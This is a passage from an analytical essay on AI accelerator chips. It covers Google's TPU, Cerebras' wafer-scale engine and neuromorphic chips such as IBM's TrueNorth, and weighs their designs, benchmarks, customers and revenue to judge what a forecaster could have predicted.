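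Google's staff ran these tests on their own chip and programs, and they did not publish what a TPU cost. They reported performance per watt instead, since power use tends to rise with the total cost of running a server. On that measure, a TPU server was 14 to 16 times as good as the GPU server, so Pichai's tenfold claim had been fair, at least against the K80, which was no longer Nvidia's newest chip. The comparison was harsher on the CPU than it needed to be, because Google reported all the CPU results at higher precision. The CPU can also calculate with 8-bit numbers, as the TPU did, and this made the one program that Google tried about 3.5 times as fast.

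The tests also show how a chip designer benefits from being close to the user. All nine papers on neural-network accelerators at the main computer-architecture conference of 2016 studied convolutional networks, which made up only 5% of Google's work. Google's designers could see the actual mix of work, though some still misjudged what users needed. In 2014 they had expected users to accept slower answers in return for large batches, but most of the developers who wanted TPUs insisted on fast answers. One team tightened its limit from 10 milliseconds to 7 when it moved its program to the chip.

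Jouppi and colleagues calculated that four times the memory bandwidth would make the TPU about three times as fast on average, while a faster clock would hardly help. The second TPU, which Google announced in May 2017, had about 20 times the bandwidth of the first and could train networks as well as run them. Google could use the first TPU despite its flaws because the chip was already far better than the alternatives for most of the company's own work.

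### From Google's data centres to other people's

Google began renting TPUs to cloud customers in 2018 but did not announce its first direct sales until April 2026. Ghoshal (2026) reports in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* that the first chips reached customers' own data centres in the second quarter and brought in a small amount of revenue. Google expected more revenue in 2027.

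The current TPU generation has separate chips for training (the 8t) and inference (the 8i). On 9 November 2026, Google added two versions, the 8tx and the 8i Max. *谷歌加速挑战英伟达？* (刘, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai, describes the 8tx as a chip that protects sensitive data even while processing it. The 8i Max puts two 8i chips in one package, which doubles the computing power, memory and bandwidth. Google's announcement, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026), reports nearly 100 TPU customers, including AI laboratories, trading firms, retailers and universities.

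The largest known outside customer for TPUs is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes with Google. In October 2025 it announced plans to use up to a million TPUs, and in April 2026 it ordered several gigawatts more. Parekh's newsletter article *AI* (2026) finds $161.2 billion in five-year leases for TPU systems in Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing. The leases are through Broadcom, which designs TPUs with Google. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that, according to the amended filing, Anthropic has also committed to pay Google at least $121.3 billion whether or not it uses the capacity.

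Parekh puts Anthropic's total commitment to TPUs at about $400 billion, which is probably too high. He counts everything Anthropic owes Google's cloud business as TPU spending, though the filing does not break that sum down by type of chip, and he adds $125 to $150 billion that Anthropic only estimates it could spend from 2028 to 2031. The figure for the leases through Broadcom is the firmest. TPUs' share of Anthropic's computing budget is harder to estimate because Parekh puts the whole budget at close to $800 billion, while the figure in Forlini's (2026) *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* is lower.

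Two other deals have not yet put any chips into use. Oracle (2026) announced on 27 October that it would offer TPUs through its cloud service, making it the first large cloud provider outside Google to do so. EconoTimes' *Google Plans to Bring Its TPU Chips to Oracle Cloud in 2027* (2026) notes that the companies disclosed neither the capacity nor the price.

The other deal, with OpenAI, is unconfirmed. The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google's AI Chips* and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plans to Buy Google's Chips as Part of Its AI Build-Out* (2026) each relied on one unnamed person, and both companies declined to comment to Bloomberg. OpenAI has advertised for an engineer to adapt its models to TPUs, which makes the report more believable. But it rented TPUs in 2025 and then said it had no current plans to use them, so a forecaster should not yet count it as a buyer.

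### The same idea in 1990

The systolic array was an old idea by 2013, even for neural networks. In a post for SIGARCH, the professional society for computer architects, Reetuparna Das lists more than a dozen "neurochips" and neural computers from the late 1980s and 1990s. Their makers intended them for translation, speech and image recognition, and self-driving cars, much the same uses as today.

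MANTRA I, from the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology, was a systolic array of up to 40 by 40 processors. Siemens built SYNAPSE-1 by linking several systolic chips, each of which did sixteen 16-bit multiplications at a time. CNAPS, from the American company Adaptive Solutions, put 64 small processors on a chip, and all of them carried out the same instruction on different data, somewhat as a GPU does. Intel's ETANN was an analog chip that stored each weight as an electric charge and added up products by combining currents, which was fast but gave imprecise results.

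None of these product lines survived until deep learning took off. Adaptive Solutions found another use for CNAPS, on a card that sped up Photoshop. The designs were sound enough for Google to return to one of them, SYNAPSE-1. Jouppi and colleagues cite it and say that architects who know such history could have a competitive edge.

One project from the period is a closer comparison to the TPU because its builders also used the chip. From 1995, researchers in Berkeley ran speech recognition on 25 workstations called SPERT-II, each with a custom chip. According to Jouppi and colleagues, SPERT-II was 25 times as fast as a standard workstation at inference and 20 times as fast at training. The inference lead is about as large as the TPU's over the CPU. But ordinary processors were then getting about 50 percent faster every year, so they would catch up with a 25-fold lead in about eight years.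 At the 2018 pace of 3 percent a year, catching up would take more than a century. GPUs kept improving much faster than that, so the TPU still needed new generations to stay ahead.

The other difference was how much computing each organisation needed. A laboratory with 25 workstations does too little computing to justify paying for a new chip every two years. Google could justify the expense because in 2013 it expected to need a second set of data centres.

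### Five later accelerators

The success of deep learning brought a second wave of chips built mainly to multiply matrices. Intel entered by buying a start-up, Nervana Systems, in August 2016. That November it promised to make training neural networks a hundred times faster by 2020. In October 2017 Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, said that the first Nervana chip would ship by the end of the year and that Facebook was giving technical advice. That chip never went on general sale. Intel presented its successors in November 2019 and named Baidu and Facebook as customers. A month later it paid about $2 billion for Habana Labs, an Israeli company with a competing design, and early in 2020 it stopped work on the Nervana training chip.

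Graphcore, a British start-up, divided its first chip into 1,216 cores and gave each its own small memory, for a total of 300 megabytes. In 2017 it published early benchmarks and claimed the chip was 10 to 100 times as fast as existing hardware. Microsoft, which had invested in Graphcore, began offering the chips to cloud customers in November 2019. Investors valued the company at about $2.8 billion a year later, but it attracted few customers. It reported revenue of $2.7 million and a loss of about $205 million for 2022. The Japanese investment group SoftBank bought Graphcore in July 2024.

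Jonathan Ross, one of the TPU's designers, founded Groq in 2016. In November 2019 the company announced a chip with a peak of 1,000 trillion operations a second. Groq's software plans every movement of data in advance, so the chip doesn't need to manage delays while it runs. It keeps all its data in 230 megabytes of very fast on-chip memory. This avoids the bandwidth limit, but a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights, which fits on a single H100, needs more than 300 Groq chips.

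Groq attracted little business until 2024, when people could try its chatbot service and see how quickly it answered. It then won paying customers, including Saudi Arabia, which committed $1.5 billion. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired Ross and other senior staff. CNBC reported a price of about $20 billion, which Nvidia did not confirm. Groq's own chips remained niche, but Nvidia, the market leader, evidently valued the design.

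Tesla presented Dojo in August 2021 as a computer for training its self-driving software on video from its cars. Tesla designed Dojo's chip, the D1, and claimed four times the performance of existing systems for the same cost. Production started in July 2023. By January 2024 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, was calling Dojo a long shot. In August 2025 he closed the project and called its second version "an evolutionary dead end" because the chips Tesla designed for its cars and robots could also do the training. In January 2026 he said that Tesla would work on a third version, so Dojo may yet survive.

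Amazon announced Trainium in December 2020, promising the cheapest training in its cloud. Customers could not rent the finished product until October 2022, when Amazon claimed savings of up to 50 percent over comparable GPU machines. Uptake was slow at first. Business Insider reported in 2024, citing an internal Amazon document, that customers' use of Trainium was a tiny fraction of their use of Nvidia's GPUs.

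Anthropic made Amazon's Trainium chip a success. Amazon committed $8 billion to Anthropic in 2023 and 2024, and Anthropic made Amazon its main training partner. In October 2025 Amazon opened a group of data centres for Anthropic with nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips. Amazon's chips made up about 5 percent of the computing power sold late that year, enough to count as consequential. According to Sean, Anthropic's amended filing commits it to pay Amazon a further $110 billion, presumably in large part for Trainium.

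### Did the customer matter more than the design?

The table compares the TPU with five later chips to test the idea that having an assured customer determined which ones lasted. That customer could be the maker itself or another company. Amazon's most important customer was a separate company in which it had invested billions. The table also includes one design feature, whether each chip had large, fast memory beside it.

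| Chip | Customer tied to the maker | Large, fast memory beside the chip | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU | Google itself | Yes, from 2017 | Consequential |
| Trainium | Amazon, then Anthropic | Yes | Consequential |
| Dojo | Tesla itself | Only at the edge of each group of 25 chips | Dead end so far |
| Nervana | None | Yes | Dead end so far |
| Graphcore | Microsoft, an investor with a small stake | No | Niche, then sold to SoftBank |
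| Groq | None | No | Niche; Nvidia licensed the technology |

Both chips that became consequential had a customer with strong reasons to keep buying, and Nervana and Groq did not. Graphcore is weaker support for this explanation, because Microsoft had invested in the company and still did not become a large buyer. Dojo is the main counterexample, because Tesla had plenty of work for the chip, controlled the software and did not need to sell any.

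Tesla lacked a reason to keep using its own chip when it could buy a better one. The D1 had a peak speed of 362 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, 16 percent more than Nvidia's A100, the leading GPU when Tesla announced Dojo. By the time Dojo went into production two years later, Nvidia was selling the H100, whose peak was 2.7 times the D1's. Peak speeds are a rough guide, but the D1's initial lead was too small to last two years. The first TPU, by contrast, was at least 13 times as fast as the GPU Google compared it with, averaged across Google's programs, and it was already in service when Google announced it.

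Tesla also planned on a much smaller scale. Its standard Dojo installation was to have 3,000 chips, with a combined peak speed about equal to that of 1,100 Nvidia H100s. By the end of 2024 Tesla had a cluster of about 50,000 H100s in Texas, equal to some 45 such installations, so it was relying on Nvidia for nearly all its needs. Google was never limited to its own chips either. It bought GPUs for training in 2013, and Pichai told investors in July 2026 that the company was running its models on both TPUs and GPUs. An in-house buyer will try a new chip and tolerate some early problems, but it will order more only if the chip proves good enough.

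Design seems to have mattered too. The TPU and Trainium both had large, fast memory beside the processor, which is very important for today's large models. Graphcore and Groq relied on memory inside the chip, as did Dojo for the most part, even though Dojo had an internal customer. Nervana had the fast memory but no such customer. These cases suggest that a new accelerator needed both. This doesn't hold for all AI chips, since AMD's GPUs have about as large a share as Amazon's chips without an internal customer. But AMD could spread its costs over games and scientific computing, as Nvidia had.

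The successes of the TPU and Amazon's Trainium are also partly linked, because Anthropic is a very large customer of both Google and Amazon, and both have invested in it. Had Anthropic failed, Trainium might now have few users despite the backing of a large cloud company, much like Graphcore's chip. The TPU would have survived on Google's own workloads, as it had for ten years.

For a forecaster, the most useful fact about the TPU was that Google had been using it for commercial work for a year before announcing it. The same test would have counted against Dojo, which was two years from production when Tesla presented it, and Trainium, which customers could not rent until 22 months after Amazon announced it.

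## Why did wafer-scale chips take years to find their market?

Cerebras, a Californian start-up, announced its Wafer Scale Engine on 19 August 2019. The chip covered most of a silicon wafer and had about 57 times the area of the largest GPU. It was about to ship, unlike Tesla's Dojo at its announcement. Cerebras presented it for training neural networks, but few organisations bought it for that. Demand grew only from 2024, when customers wanted it to run trained language models very fast.

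### Why makers cut wafers into chips

Factories make chips on silicon discs called wafers, now usually 300 millimetres across. The printing machine exposes about 8 square centimetres at a time and repeats the same pattern across the disc. The maker then saws the copies apart, discards the bad ones and packages the rest. Wiring separate packages together uses energy and slows the signals between them. According to The Economist's *Computing records*, many inventors saw that they could avoid this by connecting the chips on the wafer itself. Their attempts failed because the technology did not work or newer conventional chips overtook it.

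Defects are the main reason for cutting. A speck of dust can ruin the circuit it lands on, and a larger chip is more likely to catch one. If defects fall at random, the share of chips with none is

yield = exp(−area × defect density)

The product in the brackets is the average number of defects per chip. *100x Defect Tolerance* (Cerebras, 2025) gives about 0.1 defects per square centimetre for a modern process at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Cerebras' chips.

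| Chip | Area, cm² | Defects per cm² | Expected defects | Chance of a perfect chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small modern chip | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 90 percent |
| Nvidia H100 | 8.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 44 percent |
| Cerebras wafer | 462 | 0.1 | 46 | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| Trilogy's chip, 1983 | 36 | 8 to 11 | 300 to 400 | Effectively zero |

The last row describes the best-known earlier attempt. Gene Amdahl, the chief architect of IBM's System/360 mainframe, co-founded Trilogy Systems around 1980 to build faster machines that ran IBM's software. The Chip Letter's *Wafer Scale*, a history based on the trade press of the time, reports that in 1981 he promised a launch in 1984. Each chip was to measure 6 centimetres on a side, about the largest square the wafers of the day allowed, and replace about 120 ordinary chips.

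Trilogy planned to make every gate, the smallest unit of logic, in triplicate, so that a gate failed only if all three copies did. On paper, this gave ample protection against defects. If a chip had 30,000 gates, within the range Trilogy gave, and 350 defects each disabled one copy, about 0.4 percent of the 90,000 copies would fail. The chance that at least one gate would lose all three copies would be only about 0.2 percent.

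That calculation covers isolated defects in the gates, but Trilogy's trouble came from its factory and the wafer's wiring. *Computer Architecture and Amdahl's Law* (Amdahl and Anderson, 2007) gives the founder's own account. Trilogy needed unusual manufacturing steps, so it decided to build its own factory, which heavy rain delayed. The engineers got three-quarters of a wafer to work, but etching fluid still leaked through the layers of wiring. Fixing that would have taken about 24 months, about as long as the company's money would last, leaving nothing for selling a product. Trilogy gave up and used the remaining funds to buy another computer company. Amdahl said that if he could start again, he would first offer to pay an established chipmaker to solve the manufacturing problems.

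### How a wafer survives 46 defects

Cerebras worked with an established chipmaker, TSMC, which prints 84 identical rectangles on the wafer and extends the wiring across the gaps where a saw would normally cut. *Fast Stencil-Code Computation on a Wafer-Scale Processor* (Rocki, Van Essendelft and colleagues, 2020) describes the result as a grid of small tiles, each with one core, 48 kilobytes of memory and a router that connects it to its four neighbours.

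Small cores limit the damage from each defect. If each of 46 defects disables one core out of 400,000, the chip loses about 0.01 percent of its cores. WikiChip Fuse's *A Look at Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine* reports that the 2019 design had 1 to 1.5 percent extra cores, or 4,000 to 6,000, along with spare links. When a core fails, a nearby spare replaces it and the spare links restore the grid, so programs can still run as if on a regular array. Even ten times as many defects would use up only about a tenth of the spares, as long as they did not cluster.

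Cerebras' published figures support this arithmetic, though they are for its third chip, from 2024. That chip has cores of about 0.05 square millimetres, so 46 defects disable a little over 2 square millimetres of silicon. On a wafer of H100-sized chips, with cores of about 6 square millimetres, 59 defects would disable about 360 square millimetres. Cerebras concludes that the GPU wafer loses 164 times as much silicon. *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* (2025) gives the same numbers, so it adds little independent support.

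The advantage is much smaller in the products the two companies sell. On Cerebras' third chip, 900,000 of the 970,000 cores are active, so 7 percent are off. Nvidia turns off 12 of the 144 cores on an H100, or 8 percent. Random defects can account for only a tiny fraction of the wafer's 70,000 inactive cores. Cerebras acknowledges that its calculation is simplified, since defects can cluster and memory and wiring fill up to half the area. The 0.01 percent is therefore a minimum loss, but it explains why the design is feasible.

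The other problems were mechanical. Silicon and circuit board expand by different amounts as they warm, enough to crack the assembly, so Cerebras put a flexible connector between them. Cerebras also delivered electricity and cooling water straight to the face of the wafer, because neither could reach the middle from the edges. The whole computer drew about 20 kilowatts.

### What Cerebras announced, and what it left out

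Cerebras (2019) said the chip measured 46,225 square millimetres and had 1.2 trillion transistors, 400,000 cores and 18 gigabytes of on-chip memory with a bandwidth of 9 petabytes a second. It claimed "hundreds or thousands of times the performance of existing solutions", depending on the task.

Cerebras claimed that its wafer had 3,000 times the on-chip memory of the leading GPU and 10,000 times the memory bandwidth. Dividing the wafer's 18 gigabytes by 3,000 gives 6 megabytes, the size of the main cache on Nvidia's V100. Dividing its 9 petabytes a second by 10,000 gives 900 gigabytes a second, the speed of the V100's external memory. Cerebras thus compared the wafer's capacity with that of the GPU's small, fast memory, and its bandwidth with that of the GPU's large, slow memory. The V100's external memory held 16 or 32 gigabytes, about as much as the whole wafer or more.

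The announcement contained no price, public benchmark result or named buyer. Cerebras said only that it was running several customers' workloads. Hsien-Hsin Sean Lee, who led AI infrastructure research at Facebook in Boston, complained in a post for SIGARCH that the company had not even disclosed the chip's total speed or efficiency. AIwire (2019) reported that the clock speed and the full system's power use were also unknown, and that the first customer shipment was due in early September.

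Some of the missing details soon came out. In November, Fortune (2019) described the first complete computer, the CS-1, and named Argonne National Laboratory as a user. *Cerebras Unveils Wafer Scale Engine Two (WSE2)*, an article on the 2021 successor, later put the price of the first generation at $2 million or more.

### Fast memory, but little of it

The wafer keeps its data in static memory (SRAM), which other processors use for caches. Each core reads its own memory within one clock cycle, but SRAM takes up a lot of silicon. *Benchmarking the Performance of Large Language Models on the Cerebras Wafer Scale* (2024) reports that it occupied half the area of every core in the second chip. Capacity rose from 18 gigabytes in 2019 to 40 in 2021 and only 44 in 2024. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion weights, which take up 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each.

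For training, Cerebras got around this by keeping the weights in a separate memory cabinet and streaming them to the wafer one layer at a time. The wafer computes with each layer and sends back corrections to the weights. This works because each weight is used on a large batch of examples each time it is sent. But the same reuse lets a GPU train well with much slower memory, so the wafer's most unusual feature, its fast memory, gave it little advantage in training, the job Cerebras was advertising it for. That is probably the main reason sales for training stayed small, along with the price and the wide use of Nvidia's software.

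A test in 2020 showed that the wafer was better at programs that do very little arithmetic per byte of data. Rocki and colleagues, from Cerebras and the US National Energy Technology Laboratory, used a CS-1 to solve equations of the kind that arise in simulating fluids, on a grid of about 550 million points. The CS-1 reached about a third of its peak speed, while the 20 fastest supercomputers on a related benchmark reached between 0.5 and 3.1 percent of theirs. The comparison is loose, because the CS-1 used mostly 16-bit arithmetic and the problem had to fit in its 18 gigabytes of memory, but the gap is too large for those differences to explain easily. Rocki and colleagues attribute it to the chip's ability to move three bytes to or from memory for every operation.

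Writing a chatbot's answer for one user is the same kind of work, and the wafer can feed data to its cores much faster than a GPU can. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2025) describes an industry-wide shift towards such work. Earlier accelerators focused on multiplying two matrices, but generative models rely more on multiplying a matrix by a single list of numbers, which needs high memory bandwidth.

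Cerebras started selling inference as a cloud service in August 2024. The model's weights had to stay on the wafer, because streaming them from outside would have brought back the bandwidth limit. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights fills 140 gigabytes and needs at least four wafers. In October, Cerebras announced that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had measured 2,100 tokens a second on a model of that size, 16 times the speed of the fastest GPU service.

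That is a large gain, but far less than the memory figures suggest. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts the third chip's bandwidth at 21 petabytes a second, over 6,000 times that of an H100. At that rate the wafers could read all the weights 150,000 times a second, so 2,100 tokens a second is less than 2 percent of what the memory allows. Most of the time must go to other work, probably passing results between cores and from each layer to the next. The gain is also smaller because GPU services combine the bandwidth of several chips.

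The design that makes these chips fast also restricts their memory. Four wafers hold 176 gigabytes, not much more than the 141 gigabytes of a single H200. Loading the model leaves only 36 gigabytes for the working data of all conversations combined, which limits how many users can share the machine. A model with a trillion 8-bit weights would need 23 wafers.

Customers accept that when long waits would hold up their work. Newer models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and software agents repeat this many times in one task. Generating 10,000 tokens takes about 5 seconds at 2,100 tokens a second, and about 76 seconds at a sixteenth of that speed.

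### Who paid

Before demand for inference grew, Cerebras depended on one buyer. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, ordered a series of supercomputers from 2023 and used the first to train an Arabic language model. When Cerebras filed for a stock-market listing in September 2024, it disclosed that G42 had provided 83 percent of its revenue in 2023 and 87 percent in the first half of 2024. Cerebras's total revenue for 2023, four years after it announced its wafer-scale chip, was only about $79 million. A US security review of G42's investment in Cerebras delayed the listing, and the company withdrew the filing in October 2025.

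The scale of Cerebras's business changed in January 2026, when OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of inference capacity through 2028. The agreement was then worth more than $10 billion, but in its first-quarter results Cerebras (2026) valued the same 750 megawatts at over $20 billion. The company listed its shares on Nasdaq in May and raised $6.4 billion.

In the third quarter of 2026, Cerebras's revenue was $210.8 million, up 55 percent from a year earlier. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026) reports that revenue from cloud and other services more than tripled to $141.9 million, while hardware sales fell from $96.8 million to $68.9 million. Customers were increasingly paying for fast inference as a service instead of buying machines.

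Cerebras prefers a "core" revenue figure of $230.9 million, up 70 percent. Wheatley (2026), in *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*, explains how it differs from the official figure. Cerebras gives its largest customers warrants, which are rights to buy its shares, and accounting rules subtract their cost from revenue. The core figure adds back that cost, which was $36.4 million, but excludes revenue that Cerebras merely passes on to others, apparently about $16 million. The lower, official figure is the better guide to what customers effectively paid, since the warrants work much like a discount.

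Cerebras expects core revenue of $940 to $960 million for 2026, up from the $880 to $890 million that Cerebras (2026) forecast in August. It has $26.1 billion of contracted work still to deliver, more than 25 times that annual revenue. Much of that work is for OpenAI, which has replaced an earlier customer as the dominant one. Other large buyers are only starting. Microsoft signed an agreement in October, with few details made public, and EconoTimes' *Cerebras Core Revenue Beats Forecasts as Microsoft Deal Could Add 2027 Sales* (2026) reports that Cerebras expects the first revenue from it in early 2027. Investors have been wary. The shares had lost roughly half their value since their May debut before they jumped 17 percent on the results.

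As of December 2026, Cerebras is still a niche company, tiny next to Nvidia. In the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $51.2 billion. Cerebras' revenue in the nearest quarter was about $136 million, or 0.3 percent as much. Its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was 0.4 percent of that year-old Nvidia figure, and is presumably a smaller share of Nvidia's current sales. Revenue is only a rough measure of computing work, but no plausible correction would turn 0.4 percent into a share like the TPU's. Cerebras hopes to triple its revenue in 2027, to around $2.85 billion, which would still be under 2 percent of Nvidia's data-centre sales at their late-2025 rate.

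### What would have misled a forecaster in 2019

Trilogy's failure was the obvious precedent, but it suggested the wrong risk. Lee discussed it in his post and listed the engineering problems: transistors that vary across the wafer, uneven voltage, clock signals that drift apart, and heat. Cerebras solved them all well enough to ship. In 2019 it already had two advantages over Trilogy. TSMC was making its chip on an established process, and defect density had fallen roughly a hundredfold since 1983. A forecaster would have been wrong to expect manufacturing to fail, but right to doubt that the chip would take over AI computing.

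The size of the claimed lead would have misled people in the other direction. Neither the 57-fold advantage in silicon nor the 10,000-fold advantage in bandwidth measured how fast the machine trained networks that customers cared about, but together they suggested that it would displace GPUs. Even the named user that appeared in November was weak evidence, because a national laboratory buys unusual computers to explore them, and one such purchase does not imply orders for thousands more.

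Forecasters who doubted that wafer-scale chips had a market, because there were no prices, benchmarks or buyers, would have been right for the first five years. But those signs could not have shown that a better use would turn up. To predict that, a forecaster had to ask which jobs are limited by memory bandwidth and fit in a few tens of gigabytes. Language models that wrote one token at a time existed in 2019, so the technical case could already be made, and the fluid simulation strengthened it a year later. There was not yet evidence that millions of people would want long answers from such models, or that companies would pay extra to get them quickly.

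Cerebras's 2019 announcement promoted its chip as a way to shorten training, not as a way to meet that demand. IEEE Spectrum's *Cerebras’s Giant Chip Will Smash Deep Learning’s Speed Barrier* quotes an industry analyst who also stressed the value of training quickly. As late as March 2024, five months before it opened its inference service, Cerebras introduced its third chip as "purpose built for training the industry's largest AI models". Groq came closer to predicting the market, since it designed its 2019 chip for quick answers, but it also didn't have many customers until 2024.

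## Why did neuromorphic chips not replace ordinary ones for AI?

To use a neuromorphic chip, whose circuits imitate nerve cells, buyers usually had to change their neural networks, whereas a TPU or a Cerebras wafer could run the same kinds of network they already ran on GPUs. IBM announced the best-known neuromorphic chip, TrueNorth, in August 2014 and said it used about 70 milliwatts, roughly as much as a hearing aid. Twelve years later, neuromorphic chips do no measurable share of the world's AI computing. Those in use are mostly in research machines and small, low-power devices.

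### How a spiking neuron works

A neuron in an ordinary network outputs a number, which the chip recomputes every time the network runs. A spiking neuron outputs only pulses, called spikes. Its circuit keeps a running total and adds an input's weight to it whenever a spike arrives on that input. If the total reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a spike of its own and the total returns to zero.

Suppose a neuron has a threshold of 10 and three inputs, A, B and C, with weights of 6, 3 and −2.

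| Tick | Inputs that spike | Running total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 6 | None |
| 2 | B | 6 + 3 = 9 | None |
| 3 | None | 9 | None |
| 4 | A and C | 9 + 6 − 2 = 13 | Spike; the total resets to 0 |
| 5 | B | 3 | None |

In many designs the total also leaks away slowly, so that only spikes close together in time can set the neuron off.

The neuron in the table did five additions, one for each arriving spike. An ordinary chip that recomputed the neuron at every tick would have done 15 multiplications. Neuromorphic chips also usually store the weights beside the circuits that use them, which avoids the reads from external memory that slow GPUs down.

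How much work this saves depends on how many inputs are active and how long the network takes to reach an answer:

additions ÷ multiplications in an ordinary network = share of inputs that spike per tick × number of ticks

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs normally takes a million multiplications. If 1 percent of the inputs spike in each tick and the answer takes 10 ticks, the spiking version needs 100,000 additions, a tenth as many operations. If half the inputs spike, it needs 5 million. An addition uses less energy than a multiplication, but the chip has to fetch the weight in either case, and fetching it often uses more energy than the arithmetic. Each spike also needs a label to identify its sender, while the numbers in a systolic array need no labels because they arrive in a fixed order. When many inputs spike, a neuromorphic chip therefore skips too few operations to make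 up for this overhead.

A spike carries only one bit. A neuron can signal a larger number by sending several spikes, but matching the 256 levels of an 8-bit number takes up to 255 ticks. TrueNorth ran at about 1,000 ticks a second, so sending one such number could take about a quarter of a second. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks*, a 2025 survey, lists the overhead of converting between numbers and spikes, along with the share of silent neurons, as a main influence on how well these chips perform.

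### TrueNorth and the argument over it

IBM announced its TrueNorth chip on 7 August 2014, alongside a paper in *Science*. *Breaking News* (Shaw, Modha and colleagues, 2014), the team's own account, describes 4,096 small cores that together held a million neurons and 256 million synapses, the weighted connections between neurons. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded the work. The team hoped the design would be used in phones, self-driving cars and medical imaging, and planned a rack of 4,096 chips that would use about 4 kilowatts.

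The chip's demonstration task was to find people, cyclists, cars, trucks and buses in street video from a fixed camera. According to ChannelNews, the video measured 400 by 240 pixels at 30 frames a second, and the chip used 63 milliwatts. Science News' *Brain-inspired computer chip mimics 1 million neurons* (2014) reported that a conventional chip would need at least a thousand times the energy. IBM's paper gave a much larger advantage, about 176,000 times per event, but the comparison was with an ordinary processor simulating the same spiking network. Finding cars in a video doesn't require simulating spiking neurons, so the more relevant comparison was with an ordinary network on a GPU.

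An outsider could have made a rough version of that comparison. IBM put TrueNorth's efficiency at 46 billion synaptic operations per second per watt, where each operation adds one weight. Nvidia's K40, a GPU on sale since late 2013, peaked at 4.3 trillion operations per second at 235 watts. That is about 9 billion multiply-accumulates per second per watt, since each one counts as two operations. This gives TrueNorth about a fivefold lead, though its additions were far simpler than the GPU's 32-bit multiplications. IBM also measured 400 billion operations per second per watt on unusually busy networks, which would make the lead about 44-fold. The GPU would have run below its peak, which would widen the lead, but not to anywhere near 176,000-fold. TrueNorth's clearest advantage was that it could run on only 70 milliwatts.

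The New York Times article *A New Computer Chip Functions Like a Brain, IBM Says* (Markoff, 2014) reported the dispute that followed. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook and had pioneered convolutional networks, wrote to journalists that the video task "won't impress anyone in computer vision or machine learning." He wrote in a Facebook post that no network of spiking neurons like TrueNorth's had come close to the best accuracy on a task such as ImageNet, the photograph contest that AlexNet had won two years earlier. He thought that such tasks needed about 8 bits per neuron, and that averaging many spikes to reach that precision would slow the chip down.

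Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, compared TrueNorth to the first transistor. He told Markoff that the chip would take many generations to become competitive, but that its design could then go into mobile phones, and that GPUs never could. He was right that phones would need low-power AI hardware, but from 2017 phone makers used small tensor accelerators that run ordinary networks.

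LeCun's argument was stronger on the evidence available that week. IBM had no result on a test that other researchers used, and the chip was not for sale and could not run existing programs. Shaw and colleagues wrote that compiling the common language C++ for TrueNorth was "like using a hammer for a screw", and they had written a new programming language, a simulator and libraries for the chip.

### IBM's answer in 2016

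Two years later Steven Esser and colleagues at IBM ran convolutional networks on TrueNorth and published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They avoided the counting problem by training networks in which each neuron output only 0 or 1, so a single spike was enough to convey a neuron's output. The weights could be only −1, 0 or 1. Training ran on conventional hardware, where the program stored a more precise version of each weight, made small corrections to it, and rounded it whenever it ran the network.

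| Test | One TrueNorth chip | Larger network, up to eight chips | Conventional result that IBM quoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs in 10 classes) | 83.4 percent | 89.3 percent | 91.7 percent |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) | 55.6 percent | 65.5 percent | 65.4 percent |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 96.7 percent | 97.5 percent | 98.1 percent |

On CIFAR-10, one chip classified about 1,250 images a second using 0.2 watts. This was good evidence against the claim that spiking hardware could not be accurate, but the best accuracy and the lowest power came from different networks. The conventional results used for comparison were not the best available, since several groups had already passed 95 percent on CIFAR-10. The images were also only 32 pixels square. ImageNet programs typically used images with about 49 times as many pixels, so LeCun's own example remained untested.

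Esser's method also made the spiking network much more like an ordinary network with very low precision, which other chips can run too. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory bought a 16-chip TrueNorth system for about $1 million in 2016, but no wider market followed. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) lists TrueNorth as having reached the end of its life.

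IBM's next design, NorthPole, dropped spikes. Dharmendra Modha, who had led the TrueNorth project, presented it in October 2023. Its 256 cores multiply ordinary low-precision numbers, but it kept TrueNorth's most useful feature, memory placed next to the computing circuits. In IBM's tests on a standard image-recognition network, NorthPole processed 25 times as many images per joule as Nvidia's V100 GPU. The V100 was made with a comparable manufacturing process but was already six years old.

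NorthPole has only 224 megabytes of memory, about as much as Groq's chip, so a large language model would likewise need hundreds of NorthPole chips. In 2024 IBM produced each token in under a millisecond, which is very fast, but it used a small language model, with 3 billion weights spread over 16 NorthPole cards.

### Intel's Loihi chips

Intel kept using spikes in its neuromorphic chips but modified them. Its first Loihi chip, from 2017, had 130,000 neurons and could adjust its own weights while running. Intel made it available to researchers instead of selling it as a product. In March 2020, Intel put 100 million neurons into one machine, Pohoiki Springs.

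Loihi 2 followed in 2021, with up to a million neurons and 120 million synapses per chip. Intel called it a research chip and released free software, Lava, that it hoped the whole field would share. The main change to the neurons was the graded spike, which carries a number as well as signalling that the neuron fired. One graded spike can replace many simple ones, which removes the counting problem but brings the design closer to an ordinary network. *Robust PnP on a Neuromorphic Processor for Object Pose Estimation*, a 2026 paper, presents a Loihi 2 program that works out an object's position without asynchronous spikes.

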